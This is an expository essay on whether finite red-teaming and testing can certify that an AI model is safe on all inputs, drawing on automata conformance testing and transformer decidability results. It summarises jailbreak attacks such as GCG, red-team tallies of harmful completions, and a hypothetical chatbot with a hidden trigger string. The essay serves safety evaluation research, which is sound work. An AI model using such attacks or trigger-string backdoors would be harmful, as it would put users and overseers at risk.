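# Can a finite attacker certify safety over an unbounded set of inputs?

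## What would it mean for an attacker to certify safety?

Red teaming means attacking a system on purpose to find out how it fails. In software, the attacker is often a fuzzer, a program that generates many odd inputs and checks for crashes. With large language models, the systems behind chatbots and AI agents, the attacker may be a person typing prompts, a fixed list of known bad prompts, or a second language model trained to write them. People are tempted to report a search that finds no failures as evidence of safety. Every major AI laboratory now publishes safety evaluations before it deploys a new model, as Kaur (2026) observes in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, and regulators have begun to rely on those evaluations as their main empirical evidence.

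People usually want a safety certification to establish that no input makes the system do X. That claim covers every possible input, but the attacker has tried only finitely many. Software testers have long asked whether a finite search can ever establish such a claim. Much of the answer depends on how "input", "finite" and "failure" are defined.

### The claim and its counterexample

Let X be the set of inputs that the system can receive, and let Bad(x) be true when the system fails on input x, for instance by giving working instructions for a weapon. The safety claim is then

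for every x in X, not Bad(x).

Safety over X means that Bad(x) is false for every x in X, so a single counterexample refutes it. Suppose an attacker submits x₁, x₂, …, xₙ and every attack fails. The attacker has shown that those n inputs are not Bad, which may be worth knowing, but not that any other input is safe. Unless some further fact links the untested inputs to the tested ones, another system could behave identically on all n inputs and still fail elsewhere, however large n is.

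Karl Popper built a philosophy of science on this asymmetry. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* explains it with the example of swans. No number of white swans conclusively verifies "all swans are white", but one black swan shows it to be false. Programmers know Edsger Dijkstra's version. In *Notes on Structured Programming* (1970), he wrote that testing can be used to show the presence of bugs, "but never to show ...".

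People who repeat Dijkstra's remark tend to leave out the example behind it. His university had a computer with a circuit for multiplying two 27-bit integers. The circuit had 2⁵⁴ possible pairs of inputs, and each multiplication took tens of microseconds. The number of inputs was finite, but trying them all would have taken more than 10,000 years. *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence*, a commentary on the remark, argues that it is too strong as stated, because testing a function on every input is a proof, and this is possible when there are few enough inputs.

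Dijkstra's own conclusion was more careful than the slogan. He argued that a tester who treats the multiplier as a black box can only sample, so a convincing demonstration has to take the mechanism's structure into account. The same seems true of the general problem. A finite attacker can certify a universal claim if and only if X is small enough to exhaust or something known about the system lets the attacker extend the result from tested inputs to untested ones.

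Dijkstra argued that we need the universal claim, even though the multiplier will only ever perform a negligible fraction of its possible multiplications, because nobody knows in advance which ones it will perform. The problem is worse for safety because a hostile user can choose the inputs.

A finite attacker can still refute the claim that a model is safe on every input, because one harmful completion is enough. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) describes an attacking model that, within days and with no human expert in the loop, drew 1,315 harmful completions from Opus 4.8 and 620 from Fable 5. At least four of five independent AI judges confirmed each one. Fable 5 had improved markedly, but the next point release, Fable 5.1, produced 1,282 harmful completions on half as many families of attack. A verdict of safe or unsafe therefore applies only to the version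 tested, and the next version needs new evidence.

### What is finite about an attacker?

An attacker policy is any fixed procedure, learned or hand-written, that proposes inputs meant to make a system fail. It takes the record so far (the prompts tried and the answers received) and returns the next prompt, perhaps with some randomness. A fixed list of prompts is a policy that does not use the record. *Reward Integrity in Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for LLM Guardrail Red-Teaming* (2026) describes a loop for training a policy, in which a generator writes G attack goals, the attacking model writes K candidate attacks for each goal, the target system answers all G × K of them, and a scorer grades the answers. An update then adjusts the attacker according to how each candidate scored relative to the others with the same goal, and the loop repeats. The attacker is still one fixed procedure,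 whether we freeze it after training or count the whole training loop as the attacker.

Such an attacker is finite in several ways that people easily run together.

The attacker has finitely many parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, but this restricts it surprisingly little. A ten-line program can print every string over an alphabet in order of length, so a procedure of fixed size can eventually reach any counterexample. But if strings can have any length, it can never stop and report that there are no counterexamples.

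An attacker makes finitely many queries. This limits what it can certify, because n queries examine at most n inputs, however clever its policy is. The number of queries can still be large. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) reports that GCG, a well-known automated attack that tunes a string of text appended to a request, takes 500 steps of 512 queries each to optimise a suffix of only 20 tokens, which is 256,000 queries in total.

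The attacker also has bounded computation, which limits what it can work out between queries. Nasr and colleagues point out that formal definitions of security in cryptography cover all attackers within such a bound, for example all that run in polynomial time (time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size). A red team runs only one attacker or a handful, and their failure doesn't show that every attacker with the same computing power would fail. That is another universal claim, over attackers instead of inputs. Some computational obstacles are also too weak to justify a cryptographer's confidence. For example, a defence that a cluster of graphics processors can break in a day is not hard in the cryptographic sense.

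### How large is the set of inputs?

Whether the input set X is unbounded depends on how long inputs can be. If they are strings of any length, X is infinite, and no finite set of tests can cover it. But actual language models have a context window, a maximum amount of text they can read at once, and the strings that fit inside it form a finite set.

With continuous inputs, such as images treated as lists of real numbers, infinitely many inputs lie within any small distance of a given one. Researchers often confine the attacker to such a neighbourhood, called the perturbation set. Stored images have finite precision, but the continuous description is more useful, partly because it lets an attacker follow gradients. Testing one image covers a single point, which has no volume. Any conclusion about its neighbours requires something more, such as a limit on how fast the output can change, or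 a construction like randomized smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of an input and takes a vote.

The finite case deserves some arithmetic, since it is the one that sounds hopeful. A language model reads text in tokens, units of roughly a short word or part of one. Take a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and consider only prompts exactly 1,000 tokens long, perhaps two pages of text. There are

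(10⁵)¹⁰⁰⁰ = 10⁵⁰⁰⁰

of them. Now allow 10¹⁸ tests, which at a billion tests per second would take about 32 years. They cover a fraction of 10⁻⁴⁹⁸² of the space. The same budget would exhaust every prompt of three tokens, and one per cent of the prompts of four.

A finite context makes the number of possible prompts finite, but there are still too many to search, even without the gibberish that makes up nearly all of them. If only ten tokens were plausible at each position, there would still be 10¹⁰⁰⁰ prompts, and with two there would be about 10³⁰¹. Excluding the gibberish isn't safe either. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) mentions jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to comply with a request it should refuse) that work by appending strings that are not natural language.

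Attackers don't have to search blindly. GCG uses gradients to choose which suffixes to try, so it finds working ones after trying a tiny fraction of the 10¹⁰⁰ that this vocabulary would allow. With good guidance, an attacker can find a failure without covering the input space. Coverage matters only when the search fails, because the guidance may have led away from failures that exist.

### What a failed search might support

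Suppose, then, that the search has failed. There are at least three conclusions one might try to draw.

- **No failure exists.** For every x in X, not Bad(x).
- **Failures are rare.** If x is drawn from a stated distribution D, the probability of Bad(x) is at most some small ε.
- **Failures are costly to find.** A stated attacker, with a stated budget of queries and computation, finds an x with Bad(x) with probability at most some small δ.

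If no failure exists, the other two conclusions follow, but neither of them implies that no failure exists. Kaur calculates that zero harmful answers to 520 independently drawn prompts gives an upper bound of 0.57 per cent on the harm rate, with 95 per cent confidence. But if the prompts were drawn uniformly from the 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ above, a rate of 0.57 per cent would still mean more than 10⁴⁹⁹⁷ prompts that produce harmful answers.

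The bound also applies only to the distribution from which the test inputs were drawn. If all the failures lie in a region that the test distribution almost never samples but real users reach constantly, a clean result places no limit on the harm rate in use. Limiting that rate requires an assumption linking the two distributions, and Kaur argues that without one the test has no bearing on deployment at all. *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis* (Lee and Böhme, 2025) defines residual risk as the probability that the next test input reveals a bug when none has appeared so far. Estimates of this risk likewise apply only to a particular way of generating inputs.

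A rare failure can also be easy to trigger. Suppose a model misbehaves only when the prompt contains one particular string of 20 tokens. The failure is extremely rare under almost any distribution, but an attacker who has read the string on a web forum can trigger it with no effort. However, an attacker who can sample from D will soon find any failure that is common under D. So if that attacker needs a lot of effort to find a failure, the failure rate must be low, though only under the distribution the attacker can sample.

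What a failed attack says about cost depends on how good the attacker was. Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, put this in a form that applies well beyond the image classifiers they studied. The quantity of interest is the worst loss that any permitted change to an input can cause, averaged over inputs. Nobody can compute that worst case in general, so evaluators substitute the loss that a particular attacker f manages to cause. Since f may miss the worst input and can never do better than it, the measured risk is a lower bound on the true one:

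obscurity to f = true adversarial risk − risk measured with f.

A model with high obscurity has many failures that f does not find. These missed failures can account for all of a model's apparent robustness. One image defence kept 75 per cent accuracy under its original evaluation but none under a later one. The later evaluators suggest asking whether the evaluation would detect adversarial inputs if the model had them. For readers of a clean report, that seems a more useful question than how many attacks failed.

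(Correction: the last clause above is garbled. It should read "which is a more useful question for the reader of a clean report than how many attacks failed".)

Kaur quantifies the answer to that question. If a red-teaming campaign would succeed against 90 per cent of unsafe models and 10 per cent of acceptable ones, its failure is strong evidence that a model is acceptable, because failure is nine times as likely with an acceptable model as with an unsafe one. If it would succeed against 90 per cent of both, its failure is no evidence. Estimating the success rate against unsafe models requires running the same campaign on a model known to have the flaw, and Kaur finds that laboratories almost never report doing so. In addition, a hundred prompts from an expert who adapts each one to the previous answer count as a single trial.

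All of this must be written down before the attack starts. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) calls for a threat model, a statement of the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities, because without one a claim of defence is often either unfalsifiable or trivially false. In practice, the evidence is usually weaker. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), red teaming regularly misses failures before deployment and leaves organisations with "only partial or negative assurance".

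### Who decides what is bad?

So far we have treated Bad(x) as something we can look up. That is nearly right for a fuzzer, because crashes are easy to detect. For a language model, somebody has to define harm, and the definition needs to be more than precise. Chouldechova and colleagues give the example "the response contains the word 'hibiscus'", which any computer can check but which has nothing to do with safety.

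Language models usually sample their answers, which complicates the definition further because the same prompt can produce a refusal now and a harmful reply later. If Bad(x) means that a harmful reply has any probability above zero, then practically every prompt is bad under plain sampling. The definition needs a probability threshold or a stated number of tries. The choice matters because a prompt that produces a harmful reply one time in a hundred will produce at least one in 392 tries with probability 0.98.

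Researchers often leave the definition of a successful attack to their tools. Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as Attack Success?*, reviewed 76 red-teaming papers and found that 23 gave no definition of harm and only five developed their own. They then ran eight automated judges on the same 1,040 responses, and the reported attack success rate ranged from 1.9 to 7.7 per cent depending on the judge. Some of the disagreement was about where harm begins, such as whether an obviously joking fake news story counts as a success. Some was error, as when one judge flagged refusals because they mentioned bombs. Of the 48 responses that a human annotator had marked as successful attacks, one judge missed 21 and another missed 35. The exact figures are uncertain because there was only one annotator, but annotator error is unlikely to explain that many misses.

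Misses are what damage a clean result. Write α for the true failure rate. Chouldechova and colleagues show that the rate a judge reports will on average be

(share of real failures caught) × α + (false alarm rate) × (1 − α).

If the judge catches only a share r of real failures, an upper bound on the reported rate must be divided by r to bound α. In *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, Gao (2026) measured r at 0.06 to 0.65 for three general chat models acting as judges, and at 0.974 for a dedicated classifier. Kaur's 0.57 per cent then becomes about 0.9 per cent with the best of the three chat models and nearly 10 per cent with the worst. Even an exhaustive search proves nothing about failures the judge cannot recognise, and an attacker trained on the judge's scores gets no reward for finding them.

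False alarms weaken refutations instead. Popper accepted that an observation that seems to refute a theory may be mistaken. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compares automated judges with 6,642 human labels. It reports that the judges' accuracy was close to chance on the outputs of attacked models, and that they sometimes agreed almost unanimously and were wrong. (The human labellers saw only outputs that one judge had already flagged, so the study is better evidence about false alarms than about misses.) These errors are a reason not to treat four votes out of five from a panel of judges as final. Still, a refutation needs only one of the 620 completions from Fable 5 to be a real failure, and a person can confirm one by reading it. To check a clean result, the person would have to read everything that the judge passed, and could still miss a failure on an input that nobody tried.

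## When do finitely many tests settle a claim about infinitely many inputs?

For some systems, the results of finitely many tests determine what the system does on every other input. The tester needs some prior knowledge of the system, which varies from case to case. To compare the cases, it helps to assume that failures are obvious to any judge and that the system always answers the same input in the same way.

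### Machines with few states

A finite automaton reads a string one symbol at a time, and its only memory is which of n states it is in. Its current state and the next symbol determine its next state. Suppose some of the states are bad. The safety claim is then that no string, of any length, takes the automaton from its start state to a bad one.

Suppose the claim is false, and take the shortest string that leads to a bad state. If the machine visited some state twice while reading it, we could cut out the symbols between the two visits and get a shorter string that ends in the same bad state. So the machine never repeats a state while reading the shortest string. With only n states, it would have to repeat one if it read n or more symbols, because the starting state also counts as a visit. Hence if a machine with n states can reach a bad state, it does so on some string of at most n − 1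 symbols.

With three states and two symbols, the tester needs to try the 1 + 2 + 4 = 7 strings of at most two symbols, counting the empty one. If none of the seven leads to a bad state, no string does. With 20 states, the tester needs to try all 1,048,575 strings of up to 19 symbols, which is still easy for a computer.

A tester who can't see inside the machine can't do much better in the worst case. A combination lock, for example, moves forward one state on each correct symbol and returns to the start on a wrong one. With 20 states and two possible symbols, the lock has a 19-symbol code, and there are 524,288 possible codes. A tester who has the machine's description only needs to follow its 40 transitions. Rabin and Scott (1959) proved that an algorithm can decide from an automaton's description whether it accepts any string, and whether two automata accept the same strings.

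If "safe" means "behaves like this reference machine", certifying safety means comparing two automata. If two machines with at most n states each differ at all, they differ on some string of at most 2n − 2 symbols. We can prove this by pooling the states of both machines, at most 2n in total, and grouping together those that no string of up to j symbols can tell apart. At j = 0 there are two groups, the accepting states and the rejecting ones. If increasing j by one splits no group, no later increase will. There can be at most 2n groups, so the splitting is over by j = 2n − 2. With a two-symbol alphabet, testing every string up to that length takes 31 tests for two three-state machines and about 550 billion for two 20-state machines.

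Chen, Ma and Li (2025), in *Non-Asymptotic Length Generalization*, show that for other kinds of system, one can compute a sufficient test length from the size of a system's description exactly when an algorithm can decide whether two descriptions define the same behaviour. No algorithm can decide this for context-free grammars, which are sets of rules for nested structures such as balanced brackets. There are only finitely many grammars of a given size, so some finite test length is enough to distinguish every pair that differ. But no program can compute such a length for every size, so a tester could run all the tests needed and have no way of knowing it.

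### Building a complete test suite

These bounds help only a tester who knows n. In conformance testing, the tester has a specification, which is a machine that is correct by definition, and a black-box implementation of unknown size. The tester wants to know whether the two behave identically on every input sequence.

No finite set of tests can settle a claim about infinitely many inputs without a further assumption. As Vaandrager and Melse (2025) explain in *New Fault Domains for Conformance Testing of Finite State Machines*, if the longest test has N inputs, an implementation can follow the specification for N inputs and do something else afterwards. So the tester has to name a fault domain, the set of possible faulty systems that a test suite is guaranteed to detect. A suite is complete for a fault domain if every machine in the domain that passes all the tests is equivalent to the specification.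 The usual choice of domain is the set of machines with at most k more states than the specification.

The classic way to build a complete suite is the W-method, which Vasilevskii and Chow found independently in the 1970s. Kruger, Junges and Rot (2024), in *Small Test Suites for Active Automata Learning*, write it as

T = P · I^(≤k+1) · W.

Every test is a sequence from P, followed by up to k + 1 arbitrary inputs, then a sequence from W. P contains a way to reach each state of the specification, and W contains sequences whose outputs distinguish those states.

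For example, a turnstile has two inputs, coin and push, and starts locked. A coin unlocks it with no visible response, and further coins change nothing. Pushing a locked turnstile produces the output "locked". Pushing an unlocked one produces "free", lets one person through and locks it again. The empty sequence reaches the locked state and a single coin reaches the unlocked one, so these two sequences make up P. A single push distinguishes the two states, so W contains only that push.

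Start with k = 0, which assumes that the implementation has no more than two states. The middle part is then empty or a single input. After we drop duplicates and any test that is merely the beginning of a longer one, three tests remain:

- push, push should give locked, locked;
- coin, coin, push should give no response, no response, free;
- coin, push, push should give no response, free, locked.

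Suppose that a black box with at most two states passes all three tests. A push gets "locked" at the start and "free" after a coin, so the machine is in different states at those two points, and it has no others. The tester can therefore identify either state by pushing. The tests try both inputs in both states, then push to check which state the machine has reached. The results determine all four transitions and their outputs, and therefore the turnstile's behaviour on every sequence of coins and pushes, of any length.

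A faulty turnstile with one extra state might unlock after two pushes without a coin, while still showing "locked" both times. It uses this third state to remember the first push. It passes all three tests, but on the third push it lets someone in without paying. The suite for one extra state has six tests, and it catches this fault because one of them is push, push, push. In general, the suite for k extra states has 3 × 2ᵏ tests, so ten extra states take 3,072 tests and 30 take about 3.2 billion.

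Kruger and colleagues present the general proof in two steps. The sequences in P reach as many different states of the implementation as the specification has, because W distinguishes those states. At most k other states remain. While any of them is unreached, one more input from the states already reached must lead to a new one, so k further inputs are enough to reach them all. The tester then needs one more input to try every transition out of every state, and W again to check where each one leads.

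*Complementing Model Learning with Mutation-Based Fuzzing* (2016) gives the worst-case length of a suite for a specification with n states and |I| inputs. In terms of k, it is of the order of

|I|^(k+1) × n³.

The amount of testing needed grows polynomially with the size of the specification, which the tester knows, and exponentially with the number of extra states. *Conformance Testing of Mealy Machines Under Input Restrictions* (2022) describes that number as a measure of the uncertainty about the black box.

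This formula makes it impractical to test a language model in the same way. A chatbot that refuses everything is a machine with one state. One that refuses everything until it has read a particular string of 20 tokens needs only 19 more states, to track how much of the string it has read. Those extra states are a tiny change by the standard of the fault domain, but with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the suite that rules out such a chatbot has 10¹⁰⁰ tests.

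Further assumptions can greatly reduce the number of tests. Kruger and colleagues describe a coffee machine with four inputs for which the suite with k = 2 has 112 tests. If the tester assumes that two of the inputs play no part in reaching hidden states, 12 tests remain. A later paper, *Error-awareness Accelerates Active Automata Learning* (Kruger, Junges and Rot, 2026), considers systems in which every input after an error produces another error, as when a network connection has closed. For a toy version of the protocol that secures web connections, a reliable list of the error-free input sequences reduces the suite from seven tests to one.

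The small suites replace the omitted tests with assumptions, however, and a black-box tester cannot check that the two coffee-machine inputs really are harmless. Kruger and colleagues therefore mix the small suites with larger ones and favour whichever has been finding faults. This makes sense when looking for counterexamples, since a counterexample is valid whether or not the assumption behind the search was true, but a clean result is reliable only if the assumption was true.

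### Larger fault domains

Vaandrager and Melse think the usual fault domain is unrealistic because there is rarely a good reason to believe that an implementation has only a few extra states. Adding one yes-or-no variable to an implementation may double its number of states. Frederick Hennie had already complained in 1964 that complete testing was impractical when the number of states could increase appreciably.

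Their alternative limits the depth of the extra states rather than their number. Let A be a set of known input sequences, typically one for each state of the specification. The new fault domain contains every machine in which each state can be reached by a sequence from A followed by at most k arbitrary inputs. It can be far larger than the old one. For a model of a TCP server (the software that manages internet connections) with 55 states and 13 inputs, the old domain with k = 2 covers machines of up to 57 states, while the new one includes machines of up to 9,309.

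The tester gets this stronger guarantee without running any new tests, because Vaandrager and Melse prove that the W-method and several of its relatives are already complete for the larger domain. The turnstile's 12 tests for k = 2 therefore cover some machines with as many as 11 states. Three other well-known methods, which choose tests more cleverly to use fewer of them, lack this guarantee. For each one, Vaandrager and Melse construct a faulty machine in the larger domain that passes a suite built by that method.

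Whether real faults lie within a few inputs of a known state is an empirical question, which they leave open. A fault behind a longer code is still outside the fault domain. They cite experiments in which Hübner and colleagues planted bugs in an airbag controller and a speed monitor. W-method suites detected more of these bugs than random testing did, even when the faulty behaviour lay outside the fault domain. So a complete suite may still provide good evidence about faults outside the domain, although it can't prove there are none.

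*Complete Test Suites for Effectful Automata* (Kocsis, Koenders and colleagues, 2026) extends the W-method from deterministic machines to nondeterministic automata, which may have several possible next states, and weighted automata, whose transitions carry numbers. This can make test suites much smaller. For example, a nondeterministic automaton needs only four states to recognise the strings over a and b whose third symbol from the end is an a, while a deterministic one needs eight. The new method gives the smaller automaton a complete suite of 24 strings. As the required a moves further from the end, this suite grows quadratically with the distance, while the suite for the deterministic automaton grows exponentially.

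Again, the fault domain has changed along with the amount of testing. The 24 strings rule out only faulty deterministic machines with at most four states. Kocsis and colleagues also note that their method applies in principle to probabilistic systems, but each test then requires the exact probability of every output, which a tester can only estimate by sampling. A chatbot that samples its answers presents the same difficulty.

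### Sorting, polynomials and smooth functions

The same thing happens outside automata theory, sometimes at a much better price.

A sorting network is a fixed arrangement of comparators, each of which swaps the values on two wires if they are in the wrong order. A network with 16 wires has infinitely many possible inputs if the values can be any numbers, and even 16 distinct values can be ordered in about 2 × 10¹³ ways. By the 0–1 principle, a network that sorts every input made up of zeros and ones sorts every other input too, so 2¹⁶ = 65,536 tests are enough.

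To prove it, suppose the network fails on some list of numbers, so that a larger value b comes out ahead of a smaller value a. Replace every number up to and including a with 0 and every larger number with 1. A comparator uses only the order of its inputs, and the replacement never reverses an order, so the zeros and ones can follow the same paths as the numbers they replaced. A 1 then comes out ahead of a 0, so the network fails one of the 65,536 tests. The proof requires that the network contain only comparators, since a box that sorts every list correctly except those starting with 7,777 would also pass every test.

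With polynomials, a handful of random tests can be enough. Suppose that two complicated formulas are both polynomials, and we want to know whether they agree everywhere. Their difference is a polynomial of degree at most d, and they agree everywhere exactly when it is zero everywhere. In one variable, a nonzero polynomial of degree d has at most d roots, so d + 1 distinct test points settle the matter. For several variables there is the Schwartz–Zippel lemma. Choose each variable's value independently and uniformly from a finite set S of numbers. Then a nonzero polynomial comes out as zero with probability at most

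d / |S|.

If the degree is at most 100 and S has a million numbers, a single test misses a difference with probability at most 1 in 10,000. Three independent tests all miss it with probability at most 1 in 10¹². With 20 variables, a grid that gave certainty would need 101²⁰ points, or about 10⁴⁰.

The 520 clean prompts in the previous section could show only that failures were rare under one distribution. Three clean tests of a polynomial support the stronger claim that there are no failures at all, because a polynomial of low degree that is nonzero anywhere is nonzero almost everywhere on S. Without the bound on the degree, anyone who knew the test points could write down a polynomial that is zero at each of them and nonzero elsewhere. The tester also has to draw the points without the formula's author knowing them in advance.

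For continuous inputs, the natural assumption is a limit on how fast the output can change. Suppose every input is a list of d numbers between 0 and 1, and the system assigns it a danger score and fails if the score reaches 1. The score has Lipschitz constant L if moving every coordinate by at most r changes the score by at most L × r. The tester checks every grid point whose coordinates are drawn from 0.05, 0.15 and so on up to 0.95. Every input lies within 0.05 of some grid point in every coordinate, so if L = 2, its score is within 0.1 of that point's score. If every grid point scores below 0.9, then no input's score reaches 1. If some grid point scores 0.95, the result is inconclusive and the tester needs a finer grid around that point.

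The argument is sound, but it takes 10ᵈ tests, which is 100 for two coordinates and a million for six. A small greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels has 784 coordinates, so its grid has 10⁷⁸⁴ points. A steeper function needs even more tests, since doubling L at the same margin multiplies the number by 2ᵈ.

### Where could the assumption come from?

None of these tests can prove the assumption it relies on. Any finite record of passed tests could also have come from a system with more states, a higher degree or a larger Lipschitz constant than we assumed. Tests can refute such an assumption. If a tester finds four states of the turnstile that respond differently, it has more than three, and if two nearby inputs have very different scores, L was too small. But "this machine has at most three states" is itself a universal claim, so testing alone can't prove it, just as it can't prove the claim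 about safety.

In the cases above, the knowledge came from the system's construction. The designer of a sorting network knows that it contains only comparators, and a mathematician can read a bound on the degree off the formula. Dijkstra recommended using such knowledge for his multiplier. The developers of a neural network can read every parameter and still not know any fact of this kind strong enough to use.

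Counting states doesn't give a usable bound on test length for neural language models. A recurrent network reads text one token at a time and stores its memory in a fixed-length list of numbers. If the list holds 1,000 numbers of 16 bits each, the network is a finite automaton and the n − 1 bound applies, but n may be as large as 2¹⁶⁰⁰⁰, or about 10⁴⁸¹⁶. Transformers, the architecture behind current language models, use the whole text instead of compressing it into a fixed-size memory, so a bound for them must use another measure of complexity. Chen and colleagues derive such bounds for simplified transformers.

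A Lipschitz constant looks more promising, because one can calculate it from the weights. Each layer of a typical image classifier can stretch differences between its inputs by at most a certain factor, and multiplying these factors gives a valid constant for the whole network. This product is often so much larger than the true constant that the guarantee, though correct, is useless. Developers can instead train the network under a constraint that keeps the factors small, or wrap it in a construction such as randomized smoothing, which has a known limit on how fast its output can change. For text, choosing a distance is an additional problem. Inserting the word "not" is a tiny edit but may reverse the meaning of a request, so we shouldn't expect a useful limit on how much the right answer changes between similar prompts.

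The remaining option is to put the structure around the network. Suppose an ordinary program stands between the user and a deterministic model, and accepts only three choices in a row from a menu of 50 before it resets the model. A tester can then try all 125,000 possible inputs. The universal claim now depends on the program blocking everything else, which somebody could prove because the program is a short piece of conventional code. Users lose the ability to type what they like, which is the reason most chatbots have a language model.

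## Is there a safe test length for transformers?

A finite automaton with n states has a safe test length of n − 1, meaning that if no string up to that length reaches a bad state, no longer string does either. We would like a similar number N for transformers, which a tester could compute from the model's size. A model that was harmless on every input of up to N tokens would then be harmless on all longer inputs.

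Theorists usually study simplified transformers that read a string and either accept or reject it. We can take "accepts" to mean "does something harmful", so the safety claim is that the model accepts no string. The emptiness problem is the task of deciding whether this is true of a given model.

The link Chen and colleagues found between test lengths and decidability applies here too. A program that could compute N could decide emptiness by running the model on every string up to that length. So if emptiness is undecidable, meaning no algorithm gives the right answer for every model, no program can compute a safe length for every size.

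### Counting with attention

A transformer's attention step lets each position in a text gather information from other positions, typically the earlier ones. If attention weights those positions equally, it computes the share of them that have some property, and comparing two shares amounts to comparing two counts. C-RASP is a small programming language built on such comparisons. At each position, a program can count how many positions so far meet a condition, add and subtract counts, and compare the result with a constant. The condition may itself contain counts.

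Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues (2026), in *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers*, give an example that recognises properly nested brackets, up to four deep. Write a for an opening bracket, b for a closing one, and #a for the number of a's so far. The program accepts a string if

- 0 ≤ #a − #b ≤ 4 at every position, and
- #a = #b at the end.

The program accepts aabb but rejects abba, because after three symbols abba has two b's and only one a. To check "at every position", the program counts the positions where the inequality fails and requires that number to be zero. The inequality itself contains counts, so the program has one count nested inside another, which gives it depth two.

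Some transformers round their numbers to a fixed number of bits everywhere except inside attention, where the precision grows with the length of the text. These transformers recognise exactly the same sets of strings as C-RASP programs. Yang and colleagues prove that emptiness, the question of whether a program accepts no strings at all, is undecidable for C-RASP, even at depth two. Emptiness is therefore undecidable for these transformers too, even with two layers.

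The proof turns Diophantine equations, which are polynomial equations to be solved in whole numbers, into programs. Yuri Matiyasevich showed in 1970 that no algorithm can decide, for every such equation, whether it has a solution. For any Diophantine equation, Yang and colleagues construct a program that accepts some string if and only if the equation has a solution. The string spells out the solution, with as many x's as the value of x, as many y's as the value of y, and so on.

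Any equation breaks down into steps of the form x = c, x + y = z and x · y = z. C-RASP can check the first two by comparing counts, but it can't multiply two counts, so the string has to lay out the multiplication. For 2 × 3 = 6, with spaces added for readability, it is

xx zzyZZY zzyZZY zzyZZY.

This contains two x's, three y's and six z's, and the capitals are markers. At every y, the program checks that the z's outnumber the Z's by exactly the number of x's. At every Y, it checks that there are as many z's as Z's. Every block must then contain exactly two z's, so the program can verify the product by counting. The full program combines one such piece for each step and checks that every variable keeps the same value throughout.

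Even a short equation can make short tests misleading. The smallest solution of x² = 61y² + 1 in positive integers has x = 1,766,319,049. An accepted string must spell out x² in unary, so the corresponding program rejects every string of up to 3 × 10¹⁸ symbols but accepts a longer one. Mathematicians know how to solve this equation, but by Matiyasevich's theorem, no method can decide for every polynomial equation whether it has an integer solution. So no computable function of a program's size can bound the length of its shortest accepted string.

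The bounds that Chen and colleagues derived for simplified transformers are still correct. They cover one-layer programs, and two-layer programs that cannot compare counts with a constant. The bracket program compares counts with 4, and Yang and colleagues prove that no program in the restricted two-layer class can recognise the bracket strings. Allowing these comparisons in two-layer programs is enough to make the safe length uncomputable.

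### What rounding changes

Real hardware also rounds inside attention. If a model spreads its attention equally over a long enough text, each position's share rounds to zero, so the model can count only up to some threshold. Yang and colleagues show that these fixed-precision transformers correspond to a restricted language, C-RASP₊, whose programs can add counts but not subtract them. A C-RASP₊ program can check whether a text has at least three a's, but not whether it has as many a's as b's.

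Fixed-precision transformers have a computable safe length, which is exponential in the size of the model. The proof replaces counting with statements about what came earlier. For example, "at least three a's" becomes "there is an a, with an a before it, and another a before that". A threshold of one million takes only 20 binary digits to write in a program but a million steps in the replacement formula, so the formula may be exponentially longer than the program. An older theorem in logic shows that if any string satisfies a formula of this kind, so does a string of length at most polynomial in the size of the formula. Therefore, if the model accepts any string, the shortest one it accepts is at most exponentially long in the size of the model.

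In general, the bound can't be much better than this. A one-layer transformer that uses p-bit numbers can accept exactly the strings with at least 2ᵖ a's. If accepting a string counts as harmful, the shortest harmful text for a 16-bit version is a string of 65,536 a's. Even with an alphabet of two symbols, trying every string up to that length would take about 4 × 10¹⁹⁷²⁸ tests.

### Attending to a single position

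*Transformers Are Inherently Succinct* (Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin, 2025) studies a different simplification called unique-hard attention. Each position attends only to the position with the highest score, and a fixed rule breaks ties in favour of the leftmost or the rightmost. In this model, the length of the shortest accepted string can be doubly exponential in the size of the transformer.

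They begin with a transformer that accepts only numbered lists, such as

0000a#0001b#0010c# … #1111b#.

At each #, the transformer attends to the nearest # before it and checks that the binary number has gone up by one. Similar checks ensure that the list starts at 0000 and ends at 1111, and that neighbouring letters obey fixed rules. The shortest accepted string has 16 entries. With 30 binary digits instead of four, it would have more than a billion entries, although the transformer would be only modestly larger.

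The next step is to put many such lists one after another, like the rows of a table. From any entry, the transformer can attend to the most recent entry with the same number, which is directly above it. It can then check each entry against its neighbours to the left and above, which is enough to verify a computation in which each row shows a computer's memory at one moment. Bergsträßer and colleagues choose a computer that counts in binary from 2ⁿ zeros to 2ⁿ ones. The string must have at least one row for each value, so although the transformer's size is only polynomial in n, the string has at least 2 to the power 2ⁿ rows, which is about 10³⁰⁸ for n = 10.

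A safe length still exists for these transformers, because each one is equivalent to a finite automaton with at most doubly exponentially many states. But deciding whether such a transformer accepts any input at all is EXPSPACE-complete, meaning it is as hard as any problem solvable with exponential memory.

The two bounds differ because the two kinds of attention can find different things. Yang and colleagues' fixed-precision transformers can check whether something occurred anywhere earlier, but in general can't find its most recent occurrence. The table requires the most recent one, because an entry has to match the row just above it, not one far back. Bergsträßer and colleagues show that the problem becomes easier if every layer attends backwards and breaks ties in favour of the first match instead of the latest. Those transformers reduce to the same "somewhere earlier" logic that gave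 the exponential bound.

### Testing long but simple inputs

Zetzsche, Jiang and colleagues (2026) prove in *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression* that if a C-RASP₊ program accepts any string, it accepts one with a description of length polynomial in the size of the program. The description may include instructions such as "repeat this block 65,536 times", so a long string of a's can have a short description. They use these short descriptions to reduce the number of tests.

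The proof converts the program into an automaton with counters and takes a run that ends in acceptance. It removes all the loops from the run, then puts back a small selection of them, each repeated as often as needed to make the counter values correct. A tester can therefore skip the long strings that have no short description, which reduces the number of tests from doubly exponential to exponential in the size of the program. However, the known translation from a fixed-precision transformer into C-RASP₊ can produce a program exponentially larger than the transformer, so the reduction may be smaller when measured against the size of the transformer itself.

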